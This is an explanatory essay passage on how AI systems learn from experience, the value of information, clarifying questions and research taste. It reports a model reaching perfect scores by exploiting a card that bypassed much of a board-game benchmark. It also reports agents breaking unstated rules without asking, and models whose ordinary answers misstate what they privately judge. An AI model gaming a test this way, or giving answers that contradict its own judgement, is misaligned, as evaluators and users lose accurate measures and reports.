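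Preserving Astra's reasoning improved its score more than raising its thinking setting did. It scored 96.7% with its reasoning preserved, even at the lowest setting, but only 62.7% at the highest setting in the standard set-up. People remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the higher score is probably the fairer comparison with human learning. The lower score also depends on whether a model can tell what will be worth writing down, which matters more as tasks get longer.

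People can also build much more help into the set-up. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 95% on the public games this way, without any change to its weights. Such set-ups don't always work on other games. In ARC Prize's early tests, one from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but left it at 0% on another.

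A model can learn the games in ARC-AGI-3 without changing its weights. In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, and the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 track scored 72.6%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which used an openly available model and scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents tried short sequences of moves and stored what they learned about a test game in files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs, rather than in the model's weights.

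### What the action count leaves out

Astra used moves efficiently, but it cost much more than human players. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, which is roughly 20 times what a person was paid for a completed game. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, although the price of an AI service covers much more than electricity.

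The count also starts at the first move of the game, so it leaves out Astra's earlier training on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and perhaps on many similar puzzles. ARC Prize suspects that developers' training data covered its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours for the benchmark's number codes, though nobody had told it what the numbers meant. ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful but can't rule it out. If Astra did train on similar puzzles, it still learned the new games, as Harlow's monkeys learned new problems after practising on others. But the skill might not extend to tasks that are less like the ones in training.

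ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. The games are also short. When people succeeded at one, they took a median of about eight minutes, whereas learning a job can take months.

### Improving over many hours

Epoch AI chose a longer test, the board game Earthborne Rangers. It is played mostly with cards, and players explore a wilderness and complete objectives. The opening part takes a person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of attempts. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it.

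In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI gave models the rulebook and a place to keep notes, then had them play the opening part of a board game up to 30 times. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so the rest were practice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve, and all three stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21 objectives.

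The models kept playing recklessly. Enemies and obstacles remove cards from a player's deck, and a day in the game ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round this way, while random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, so they got only about half as many rounds as the expert. They also experimented little with different decks, even though the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst.

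Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compared each model's score after eight practice games with its score after none. In July, the difference was either indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three.

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card that let it bypass much of the game, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page for one of the benchmark's researchers. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch banned it to measure broader learning. Epoch now reports that leading models score above the human median on average and occasionally match the best person.

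These scores don't show that the models learn as fast as people, because a model can score well by starting at a high level. The comparison included only 13 people, some with experience of the game, and Epoch had to measure their improvement differently. Practice stopped helping quite early, and going from 10 games to 18 made little difference. An outside audit in July found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. The auditors also thought that Epoch's set-up was limiting the models, so better note-taking tools might produce larger gains.

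*EdgeBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to practical work, with 134 tasks in which an agent works for at least 12 hours and gets feedback along the way.

### Notes and changed weights

All of this learning stays outside the weights, so a fresh copy of the model without the notes has none of it. People can read the notes, correct them and give them to another system. But notes take up space in a limited input, and the model has to find the right one and apply it. Some knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is also hard to put into words. When Epoch gave its models an experienced player's written advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

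Developers could instead keep training a model on its new experience. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages old skills. The one-number model from the previous section shows how this happens. Its loss was θ² on task A and 4(θ − 10)² on task B. Training on A alone brings θ to 0, where the loss on A is 0. Training on B alone then moves θ to 10 and raises the loss on A to 100, because there are no longer any examples from A to pull θ back. A large network has billions of weights, so there are often settings that suit both tasks, but training on B alone doesn't steer the network towards them.

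One way to reduce forgetting is to mix old examples with the new ones, but this takes more computation as the old material builds up. Another is to change only a small part of the network. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts by ordinary training, and its score on a separate question-answering test fell by 89%. When they updated only the memory entries most relevant to the new facts, the model learned just as much and the score fell by 11%. The type of training matters too. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on worked examples, apparently because it changes the model's behaviour less for the same improvement. These results are encouraging, but a deployed model would have to learn from a long stream of varied experience without anyone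 selecting what it learns from.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training before release can't replace this kind of learning. Any agent is far smaller than the world around it, so it can't store the right action for every situation. It has to rely on approximations, and the most useful ones depend on where it is now. A taxi driver who moves to a new city is better off learning its streets in detail than learning a little about every city. Faster computers don't remove the problem, because other agents use them too, which makes the world more complex.

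This is a good argument that deployed systems must keep adapting, but it doesn't prove that their weights must change. A system that was good enough at keeping and using notes might adapt just as well, and models are getting better at this. Either way, learning after release is risky because, as Epoch points out, a model could acquire dangerous capabilities that nobody could have found by testing it beforehand.

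The best AI systems of late 2026 need less experience than people do to learn short tasks with fixed rules and immediate feedback. They can improve over tens of hours by using their own notes, though the gains level off early and may be smaller than a person's. They have not yet shown that they can build up skills over months of work, as an apprentice does, while keeping the skills they already have.

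## How should an agent decide what to find out?

A good learner still has to decide what to learn. Finding things out takes time and money, and most facts would not change what the agent does. Decision theorists therefore estimate the value of information before anyone has it. This value is how much an agent's expected result improves if it can learn something before it decides.

Suppose a doctor can give a patient one of two treatments. Treatment A succeeds 60% of the time. Treatment B is new, and its success rate is equally likely to be 90% or 20%. B's overall chance of success is therefore 55%, so if the doctor has to choose now, she should choose A. If she could find out B's true success rate first, she would use B when it was 90% and A when it was 20%. The overall chance of success would then be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%, so the knowledge is worth 15 percentage points.

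A test that is right 80% of the time is worth less. If it favours B, there is an 80% chance that B is the good version, and B's chance of success is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76. If it comes out against B, the doctor uses A. The two results are equally likely, so the expected result is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.68, and the test is worth 0.08. In general:

value of information = Σₖ P(eₖ) maxₐ E(U given a and eₖ) − maxₐ E(U given a)

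Here eₖ is each possible result of the test, a is each option, and E(U) is the expected value. The first part uses the best option after each result, and the second uses the best option without any result.

A test that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing here. Even if it favoured B, B's chance of success would be 58.5%, so the doctor would use A anyway.

### Why free evidence doesn't hurt on average

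I. J. Good, who also gave the early definition of an ultraintelligent machine, proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected result. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the proof to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can work out a horse's chances from its jockey alone or from everything known about the race. Ayer's puzzle is why the bettor should use the second probability if both are correct for the evidence behind them. Good answered that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to do at least as well.

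The treatment example shows how the proof works. Each entry in the table is the probability of a test result multiplied by the treatment's chance of success after that result.

| | Test favours B | Test favours A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Use B | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Use the better one | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

Without the test, the doctor has to pick one of the first two rows. With the test, she can take the larger number in each column, which is never below the number in the row she would have picked, so her total can't be lower. The same argument works for any number of options and results. The totals are equal only if one option is at least as good as the others whatever the result, so that she never has a reason to switch.

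Others saw this before Good. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes an unpublished version that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The proof depends on several assumptions. Looking must not change the thing in question, as it does in a film Skyrms mentions, where a man lights his match to make sure it is dry. The agent must also expect to use the evidence well. An investor who knows that she sells in a panic whenever prices fall may do better by not checking them. Other people's reactions matter too. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can fail in games, where extra information can lower an agent's expected result. For example, someone who takes a genetic test may have to pay more for insurance if the insurer knows about the test.

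The theorem also fails for some theories of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box holding $1,000. A good predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected her to take that box alone. An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence of what the predictor did, so she takes only the closed box. Skyrms points out that she would refuse a free look inside it. She knows that after looking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and people who take both usually find the closed box empty. Causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by its effects, was partly a response to cases like this.

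Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is only about averages. In one case out of ten, the doctor's test will point to B when B is the bad version. The agent also calculates the average from its own prior, which may be wrong. The coin predictor whose prior included only two-headed and two-tailed coins was certain after one toss, so it would have calculated that a second toss had no value. An agent can't discover a possibility its prior leaves out by calculating the value of information from that same prior.

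### Surprising but useless facts

To calculate the value of information, an agent has to know what decisions it will face. Scientists often don't. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty, whatever anyone later does with the answer. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possibilities, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it. The doctor starts with one bit of uncertainty about treatment B. The 80% test leaves 0.72 bits, so its expected information gain is 0.28 bits.

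Information gain can differ greatly from value. Suppose B succeeded either 50% or 20% of the time. The doctor would still gain a full bit by finding out which, but would use A in both cases, so the answer would be worth nothing. The patient's birthday would provide about 8.5 bits and wouldn't help either. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing tomorrow would gain only 0.08 bits on average from a perfect inspection, but the inspection could save many lives.

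Information gain is still a sensible goal for an agent that doesn't know what it will need later, as long as someone has chosen what the information should be about.

### What choosing one's own questions buys

Suppose a program worked last month, and one of the 1,024 changes since then broke it. A programmer can test the version halfway through to learn whether the fault came in the first 512 changes or the last 512. Each further test halves the range, so ten tests find the change. Testing versions at random would take about 1,500 tests on average, because the programmer would have to hit both the last working version and the first broken one.

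Each of the ten tests has two equally likely results, so each gives one bit of information, and picking out one possibility from 1,024 takes ten bits. Random tests soon become wasteful because the programmer could have predicted most of the results. *Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012) gives the general rule for finding a boundary. To locate it within an error of e, a learner needs on the order of 1/e random examples, but only log(1/e) chosen ones. Researchers call choosing examples this way active learning.

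An agent can also learn things by choosing its actions that it could never learn by watching. A child may notice that a parent is angry whenever a brother misbehaves, without knowing which causes the other. The child can find out by misbehaving and seeing whether the parent gets angry.

These advantages depend on reliable answers and a roughly correct picture of the problem. If the programmer's first test gives the wrong result, the next nine will lead to the wrong change. Gureckis and Markant describe a 1992 system for recognising handwritten digits that could draw its own characters and ask a person what they were. It soon began asking about shapes halfway between a 3 and an 8, and the person's inconsistent answers disrupted its learning. A wrong belief can also persist because it keeps the learner from testing it. Someone who avoids people after a bad first impression, for example, will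 never learn which of those impressions were mistaken. An occasional random sample is an easy safeguard because it can turn up evidence that the learner didn't think to look for.

### Trying things while using them

So far the doctor has been able to learn from a separate test. But often an agent can learn about an option only by using it, so it has to balance exploration (acting to learn) against exploitation (taking the best option it knows of).

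If the doctor has only one patient, she should use A. But suppose she has 100 similar patients and tries B on the first. This lowers that patient's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55. If B succeeds, the probability that B is the good version rises from 50% to 82%, and she continues with B. If B fails, the probability falls to 11%, and she goes back to A. On average, each later patient's chance of success rises from 0.60 to 0.695, so the trial is worthwhile even if there is only one later patient.

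Calculating the best plan becomes very hard with many options, so researchers use simpler rules. In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent picks a possible version of the world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if that version were true. The doctor would have a 50% chance of giving B to the first patient. If B succeeded, the chance of giving it to the next patient would rise to 82%, and if B failed, the chance would fall to 11%. The agent automatically explores less as it becomes more certain.

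Another method, the upper confidence bound, gives every option an optimistic score:

score = average result so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of tries, n is the number of tries of this option, and results lie between 0 and 1. The agent always takes the option with the highest score. Suppose one slot machine has paid out on 60 of 100 plays and another on 2 of 4. Their scores are about 0.9 and 2.0, so the agent plays the second machine. If that machine kept paying out half the time, the agent would return to the first after playing the second nearly 60 times in total.

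With both methods, the total loss from not always choosing the best option grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries. This guarantee applies when one try doesn't affect the next, as with slot machines. It doesn't apply when one bad experiment can do permanent damage, so an agent in that situation has to learn about some actions without taking them.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

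Reinforcement learning works poorly when rewards are rare. An agent that starts in a large maze with a single prize may never reach it by accident, so it has nothing to learn from. Developers sometimes add a second reward for curiosity. The agent tries to predict what it will see next, and gets a reward when the prediction is wrong. Unfamiliar places are hard to predict, so the agent explores them until it can predict them, then moves on.

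The flaw appears if the maze contains a television showing random pictures. The agent can never predict the next picture, so the reward never runs out. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this with a television that the agent could control, and the agent took much longer to learn the way to the goal.

The agent fails because an unpredictable result isn't necessarily informative. Suppose an agent tosses a coin and starts out thinking every bias equally likely. The first toss has one bit of uncertainty, and the agent can expect to gain about 0.28 bits of information about the coin's bias from it. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the next toss is just as hard to predict, but the expected gain is only about 0.007 bits. A reward for prediction error would keep the agent tossing forever, while a reward for information gain would soon make it stop.

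Calculating information gain exactly is too difficult for large neural networks, so developers approximate it. One approach is to reward the agent when its predictions improve, rather than when they are wrong. Another is to train several networks and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. The predictions differ for unexplored rooms, but after enough training on random pictures they all converge on the same average.

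Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter described the ideal version in 2013. Their knowledge-seeking agent's only goal is to gain information about which world it is in. Like AIXI, it relies on a prior that no computer can calculate exactly. The worlds it considers include random ones, but they proved that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it eventually learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take. However, it has no reason to prefer finding a cure for a disease to learning an equally informative but useless fact.

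### The cost of thinking

An agent also has to decide how long to think. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of such decisions, known as metareasoning, around 1990. They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's final choice minus the loss caused by the delay. A chess player with one good move and several terrible ones should play the good move at once. A player with two promising moves of similar strength should think longer, unless the moves are so similar that the choice hardly matters.

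*Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (2013) applies this approach to an agent that must fight or flee. The right choice depends on whether a logical formula is true, and the agent's proof program hasn't finished running. The agent uses the partial proof to estimate the probability that the formula is true. It compares this estimate with the probability at which fighting and fleeing would be equally good, and considers whether continuing the proof would be worth the delay.

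Thinking brings in no outside evidence, but Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still applies to thinking if the agent's present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterward. If the agent expects to become more confident, it should already be more confident now. When this condition holds, more thinking can't lower the expected result, apart from the time and computation it uses, so those are the only reasons to stop.

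Deciding how long to think also takes thought, which could go on forever. Russell and Wefald dealt with this by using quick estimates and looking only one step ahead. Looking one step ahead can miss facts that are useful only in combination. Suppose treatment B succeeds 90% of the time if two of the patient's genes match and 20% of the time if they don't, with each gene equally likely to be either of two types. Testing one gene leaves the odds of a match at 50%, so a one-step calculation gives each test a value of zero, even though doing both tests is worth 0.15.

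### How well people choose their evidence

People often learn more when they choose their own evidence. Some of the advantage comes from better evidence, so psychologists also test "yoked" learners, who see what another person chose to look at. In a 2006 experiment that Gureckis and Markant describe, adults switched coloured lights on and off to work out which ones controlled the others. They learned more than yoked participants who saw the same results. One explanation is that people choose observations to test their own ideas, and a yoked learner may have different ideas.

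In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) found that the effect of choosing depended on the structure of the problem. MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage of active learning.

People don't always choose the most informative thing to find out, though. In *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014), players searched a grid for three hidden rectangles. They paid for each square they uncovered and much more for each mistake in their final answer. Where two rectangles touched, on average half the squares along the join showed the wrong colour, so these squares were hard to predict but not very informative.

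Information gain best explained the choices of only 9 of the 43 players. Uncertainty about a square better explained the choices of 27 players (63%). Of these, 16 seem to have ignored the interference and looked wherever they were unsure of the true colour. Only the other 11 behaved a little like the agent with the television, favouring squares whose displayed colour was hard to predict. The remaining seven players tended to look where they expected to find a rectangle.

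People also simplify the problem of choosing what to ask. Markant, Settles and Gureckis found in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty* that learners prefer questions that distinguish between two possibilities at a time, even when another question would give information about all of them. This is less efficient in theory, but may be sensible for someone who can't keep many hypotheses in mind.

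*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models at a version of Battleship. A player could ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions about the hidden ships and fire up to 40 shots. People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game, spread over the early and later turns. Llama 4 Scout, a much weaker model, used nearly all of its questions, mostly at the start, and 18.5% of them could not have given it any new information.

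Better questions helped the weaker models little until they also had help using the answers. The researchers first gave them a program that generated many possible boards and chose the most informative of the questions each model suggested. The questions improved, but the models' scores for hitting ships rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then had the program pick the shots too, and ask a question only if it would sufficiently raise the chance of a hit on the next turn. Llama's score went from 0.37 to 0.76, and it beat human players in about 82% of comparisons.

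### Whether language models ask for what they need

If someone says that Janet ate one of her eggs and asks how many are left, the right response is to ask how many she had. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this skill by removing one necessary fact from a problem and asking models to choose the question that would supply it. The leading models of the time scored over 80% on school mathematics but only 40–50% on logic and planning. They often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete problem.

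Real requests often lack more than one fact. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested models including GPT-5 on problems with up to four missing facts. The models almost always detected that something was missing but underestimated how much. When a logic problem lacked two facts, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as they were too high. No model picked exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time.

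A poor first question usually did little harm if the second was useful. Models more often failed because they stopped asking too soon. In medical problems, models that asked all the necessary questions in the wrong order gave less accurate answers, since one finding determined which question made sense next.

Some models recognise that a question is ambiguous but still don't ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on ambiguous questions such as "Who was the president?" Most of the models recognised the ambiguous questions 60–80% of the time when asked whether a question was ambiguous. But when they were simply asked to answer, they nearly always did, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. They asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia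 passages.

Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because people tend to reward answers that look helpful. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) likewise suggests that models rarely express uncertainty because people prefer confident replies. That explanation would fit with GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, where exploring was the only way to score. None of these studies tested Astra, so it may also be better at asking people than the models they did test.

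Guessing can do more damage when an agent has tools. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made versions in which the goal, the background information or the rules were vague or missing. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four set-ups. The agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions, but only 12.5% of the time without a stated goal. When something was unclear, they asked for clarification in only about one run in ten in three of the set-ups, and in about one in four in the other.

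Missing rules caused the most trouble. The agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but in every one they finished, they broke at least one rule they hadn't been told about. Calling these tasks failures is harsh, since the agents couldn't have known every rule, but they also rarely asked for clarification. The researchers estimated that if every request for clarification had led to full instructions, success would have risen to 36.6% on tasks with a missing goal, but only to 3.2% on tasks with missing rules.

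An agent can tell when it lacks a goal, but it may not notice an unstated rule, because the task can look complete without it. The agent would have to suspect that such rules exist and ask a general question, such as whether any files are off limits. Asking takes a few seconds, so it is worthwhile even if the answer is usually no, as long as an occasional yes would prevent a serious mistake.

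## Can AI choose questions worth asking?

The doctor in the last section already knew which two treatments to compare, and the Battleship players knew the ships were somewhere on the board. Researchers often have to think of the question themselves before anyone can estimate what an answer would be worth.

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that there was very little evidence that AI could choose questions worth asking. Machines took over calculation and then much of algebra, and they are now taking over proof. Ord places two kinds of work above proof: asking the right questions and opening new fields. Even someone who could instantly tell whether a question was important would still have to find the important ones. So there are three abilities to look for: judging a question that someone else supplies, thinking of a good one, and inventing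 the concepts that make new kinds of question possible.

### Too many statements to try

Ord imagines a machine that can prove any true statement in a microsecond, and argues that it would still make no useful progress by trying statements one by one. There are about 10¹³⁶ ways to fill a line of 80 characters from a set of 50 symbols, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ particles. If the machine started with the shortest lines and worked until the last stars burned out, in perhaps 100 trillion years, it would get through only lines of up to 16 characters.

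Nearly all of these lines are gibberish, and some knowledge of mathematics shrinks the search. Suppose a searcher could narrow each character down to two plausible options, given the ones before it. That would leave 2⁸⁰ lines of 80 characters, or about 10²⁴, and the machine would take 38 billion years to search them. This is still hopeless in practice, but it shows how much depends on the searcher's prior. Language models are first trained to make this kind of prediction.

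AI systems can find proofs even though there are far more possible proofs than possible questions, since a proof is usually much longer than the statement it proves. They can do this because they don't search blindly. The number of possible questions supports Ord's claim that the ability to prove things isn't enough to make progress in mathematics, but it doesn't show whether AI systems can also find good questions.

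Ord has a better reason for doubt, based on how AI systems learn. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, which gives reinforcement learning a reward, but it can't check in the same way whether a question is worth asking. It is hard to see how a system would learn to choose good questions, unless it picked up the skill as a side effect of reading mathematics or learning to prove things. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) likewise describes a lack of clear signals for training or testing this kind of judgement. Ord concludes that there is very little evidence either way.

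### How much of a theorem is in its question

Ord also tries to measure how much of a theorem's information is in the question. A yes-or-no question and its answer together give a theorem, and the answer is a single bit, so the question already contained the rest. The answer adds even less if people could guess it. If mathematicians are 90% sure that a conjecture is true, learning the answer gives them about 0.47 bits on average.

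Answering a question that asks for a particular object takes more information than answering a yes-or-no question. The answer to "Is 2⁶⁷ − 1 prime?" takes one bit, while the answer to "What is the smaller factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1?", which is 193,707,721, takes about 28.

Ord concludes that finding the right question can be half of the work or more. The calculation shows that a question contains many choices, but it can't show that making them well was half of the work. Bits measure how much someone has specified, which is different from how hard it was to specify or how much it matters. Asking whether one random 500-digit number divides another takes over 3,000 bits, but the answer interests nobody. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to find the one remaining bit, which is whether it is true. The doctor's case showed the same difference between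 information gain and the value of information.

### Who posed the problems that AI solved

The famous AI results of 2026 answered questions that people had already chosen. In May, an AI system disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can ever break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's result concerns a flow driven by an outside force, which "blows up" in a finite time, according to *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen,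 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had just announced a related result with Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of misconduct. *After Math* describes a debate over how much people and machines each contributed to the solution, but people had clearly chosen the problem.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, accepts Ord's observation but draws the opposite lesson from it. If AI can't ask powerful questions, then it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without that ability. Patel takes this as a sign of how far problem solving alone can go.

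The reply is good, but it probably concedes too much. A long proof depends on intermediate statements, called lemmas, and a system that finds the proof has to work out which lemmas are worth trying. There are as many possible lemmas as possible theorems, so Ord's counting argument applies to lemmas too. An AI system that proves a hard theorem without being told the steps must therefore be able to ask some good questions. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reports from experience that AI systems are "already producing beautiful new ideas" and do far more than carry out familiar arguments quickly. However, the main theorem gives these smaller questions a purpose, and a lemma is shown to be useful as soon as it helps the proof, while there is no such test for a question that opens a line of research.

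Mathematicians eventually decide which questions were good, but it takes them a long time. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* summarises a July talk in which Tao described several stages of problem solving. First someone finds a proof and verifies it, which AI does fairly well. Then people have to evaluate and explain the proof, other mathematicians have to want to use it, and finally it has to reach the textbooks. These stages begin after someone has posed the problem, but the later ones are also a slow test of whether it was worth posing. A developer who wanted to train a model on that judgment might have to wait decades for it.

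In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) calls problem solving a proxy for the deeper goals of mathematics, one that worked while proofs were scarce but has stopped working now that they are abundant. He adds that most frontier problems remain unsolved even after massive computation. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, expects people to remain essential for identifying promising questions. This forecast comes from mathematicians, who have been surprised several times this year.

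### Judging an idea before anyone tries it

Researchers use "research taste" to mean the ability to tell in advance which questions and approaches will prove worthwhile. The easiest part to test is choosing between ideas that already exist. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a language model to predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and its predictions were more accurate than those of human experts in language research.

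*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends this to models with 8 billion weights, small by current standards. After training on comparisons between ideas, these models could outperform leading models at the same task, and some of the skill carried over to other fields. So models can be trained in this kind of judgement when past experiments provide the right answers. But those answers only cover which idea scored higher on a benchmark, not whether the benchmark was worth improving on.

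AI agents seem to have more trouble choosing among their own ideas. In *rTaste* (2026), an agent reads about a topic and proposes five small experiments. Before any of them runs, it forecasts whether each will reach a preset threshold and ranks all five. The forecasts were more accurate than using the overall success rate as the forecast for every experiment. But the agent's reading and searching didn't make them measurably better than forecasts from the same model acting only as a judge. There was also no evidence that the experiment the agent ranked highest was better than the one it proposed first. Five proposals from one agent may be close in quality, which would make them hard to rank.

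A researcher also has to know whether a question is still open. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested models on 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 98% of the questions as unstudied. Its ordinary answers plainly described them as unstudied only 8% of the time, and otherwise made them sound partly studied. All six leading systems had gaps of 30 to 90 percentage points between their direct judgments and their ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones tended to judge more accurately and to have larger gaps.

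The same pattern appeared in the last section, where models recognised ambiguous questions but answered them anyway. Here it could lead a researcher to abandon a good question. Zyskind largely fixed the problem without retraining, by building the answer from the model's separate judgement and from checks of the papers it cited. Astra then clearly reported 95% of the questions as open, so the fault lay in how the model used its knowledge.

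### Coming up with ideas

A research idea can seem better as a proposal than it does after someone tries it. Chenglei Si and colleagues found that expert reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. But after other researchers carried out both sets of ideas, ratings fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The first result alone would have suggested that AI was already better than human researchers at generating ideas.

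Newer tests try not to rely on first impressions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a snapshot of the research literature that stopped in 2025, had them write proposals, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The test covered four research areas and more than 90,000 proposals. The models reached about 26% of the human level in matching the literature that the real papers cited, and 18% in matching those papers' ideas. They picked up the fields' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use.

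Matching what people did next is a doubtful measure of taste, because researchers follow fashion and funding, and a good proposal that nobody else thought of would get no credit. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *What Proves You Wrong* and instead require each proposal to name the result that would prove it wrong. They compared proposals from four leading models, based on 200 groups of related papers. The models' ranking was very stable, and the differences came mainly from the quality of the proposed tests and measures rather than from fluent writing. A proposal with a good test is easier to evaluate, but its question may still be unimportant.

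The most direct evidence comes from letting agents do the research, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In what they call shadow evaluations, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its usual data. The agent had full internet access, six days, $3,000 for the language model and more money for experiments, but it couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public.

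The papers' original authors then graded the results as if for a leading conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the authors thought their first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents did poorly once those hypotheses ran into difficulty. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had 110 hours left.

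Many of these rejections relied on small or artificial datasets, which can't settle much. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect a real effect only 30% of the time and report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. By Bayes' theorem, a negative result lowers the probability only from 30% to about 24%. A researcher who drops the idea at that point has treated weak evidence as strong.

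AI reviewers also gave the agents plenty of criticism, and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the original authors, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

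Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of the team were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself explosively. The team disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early conclusions. Still, the scores were low enough that a modest bias wouldn't change the verdict.

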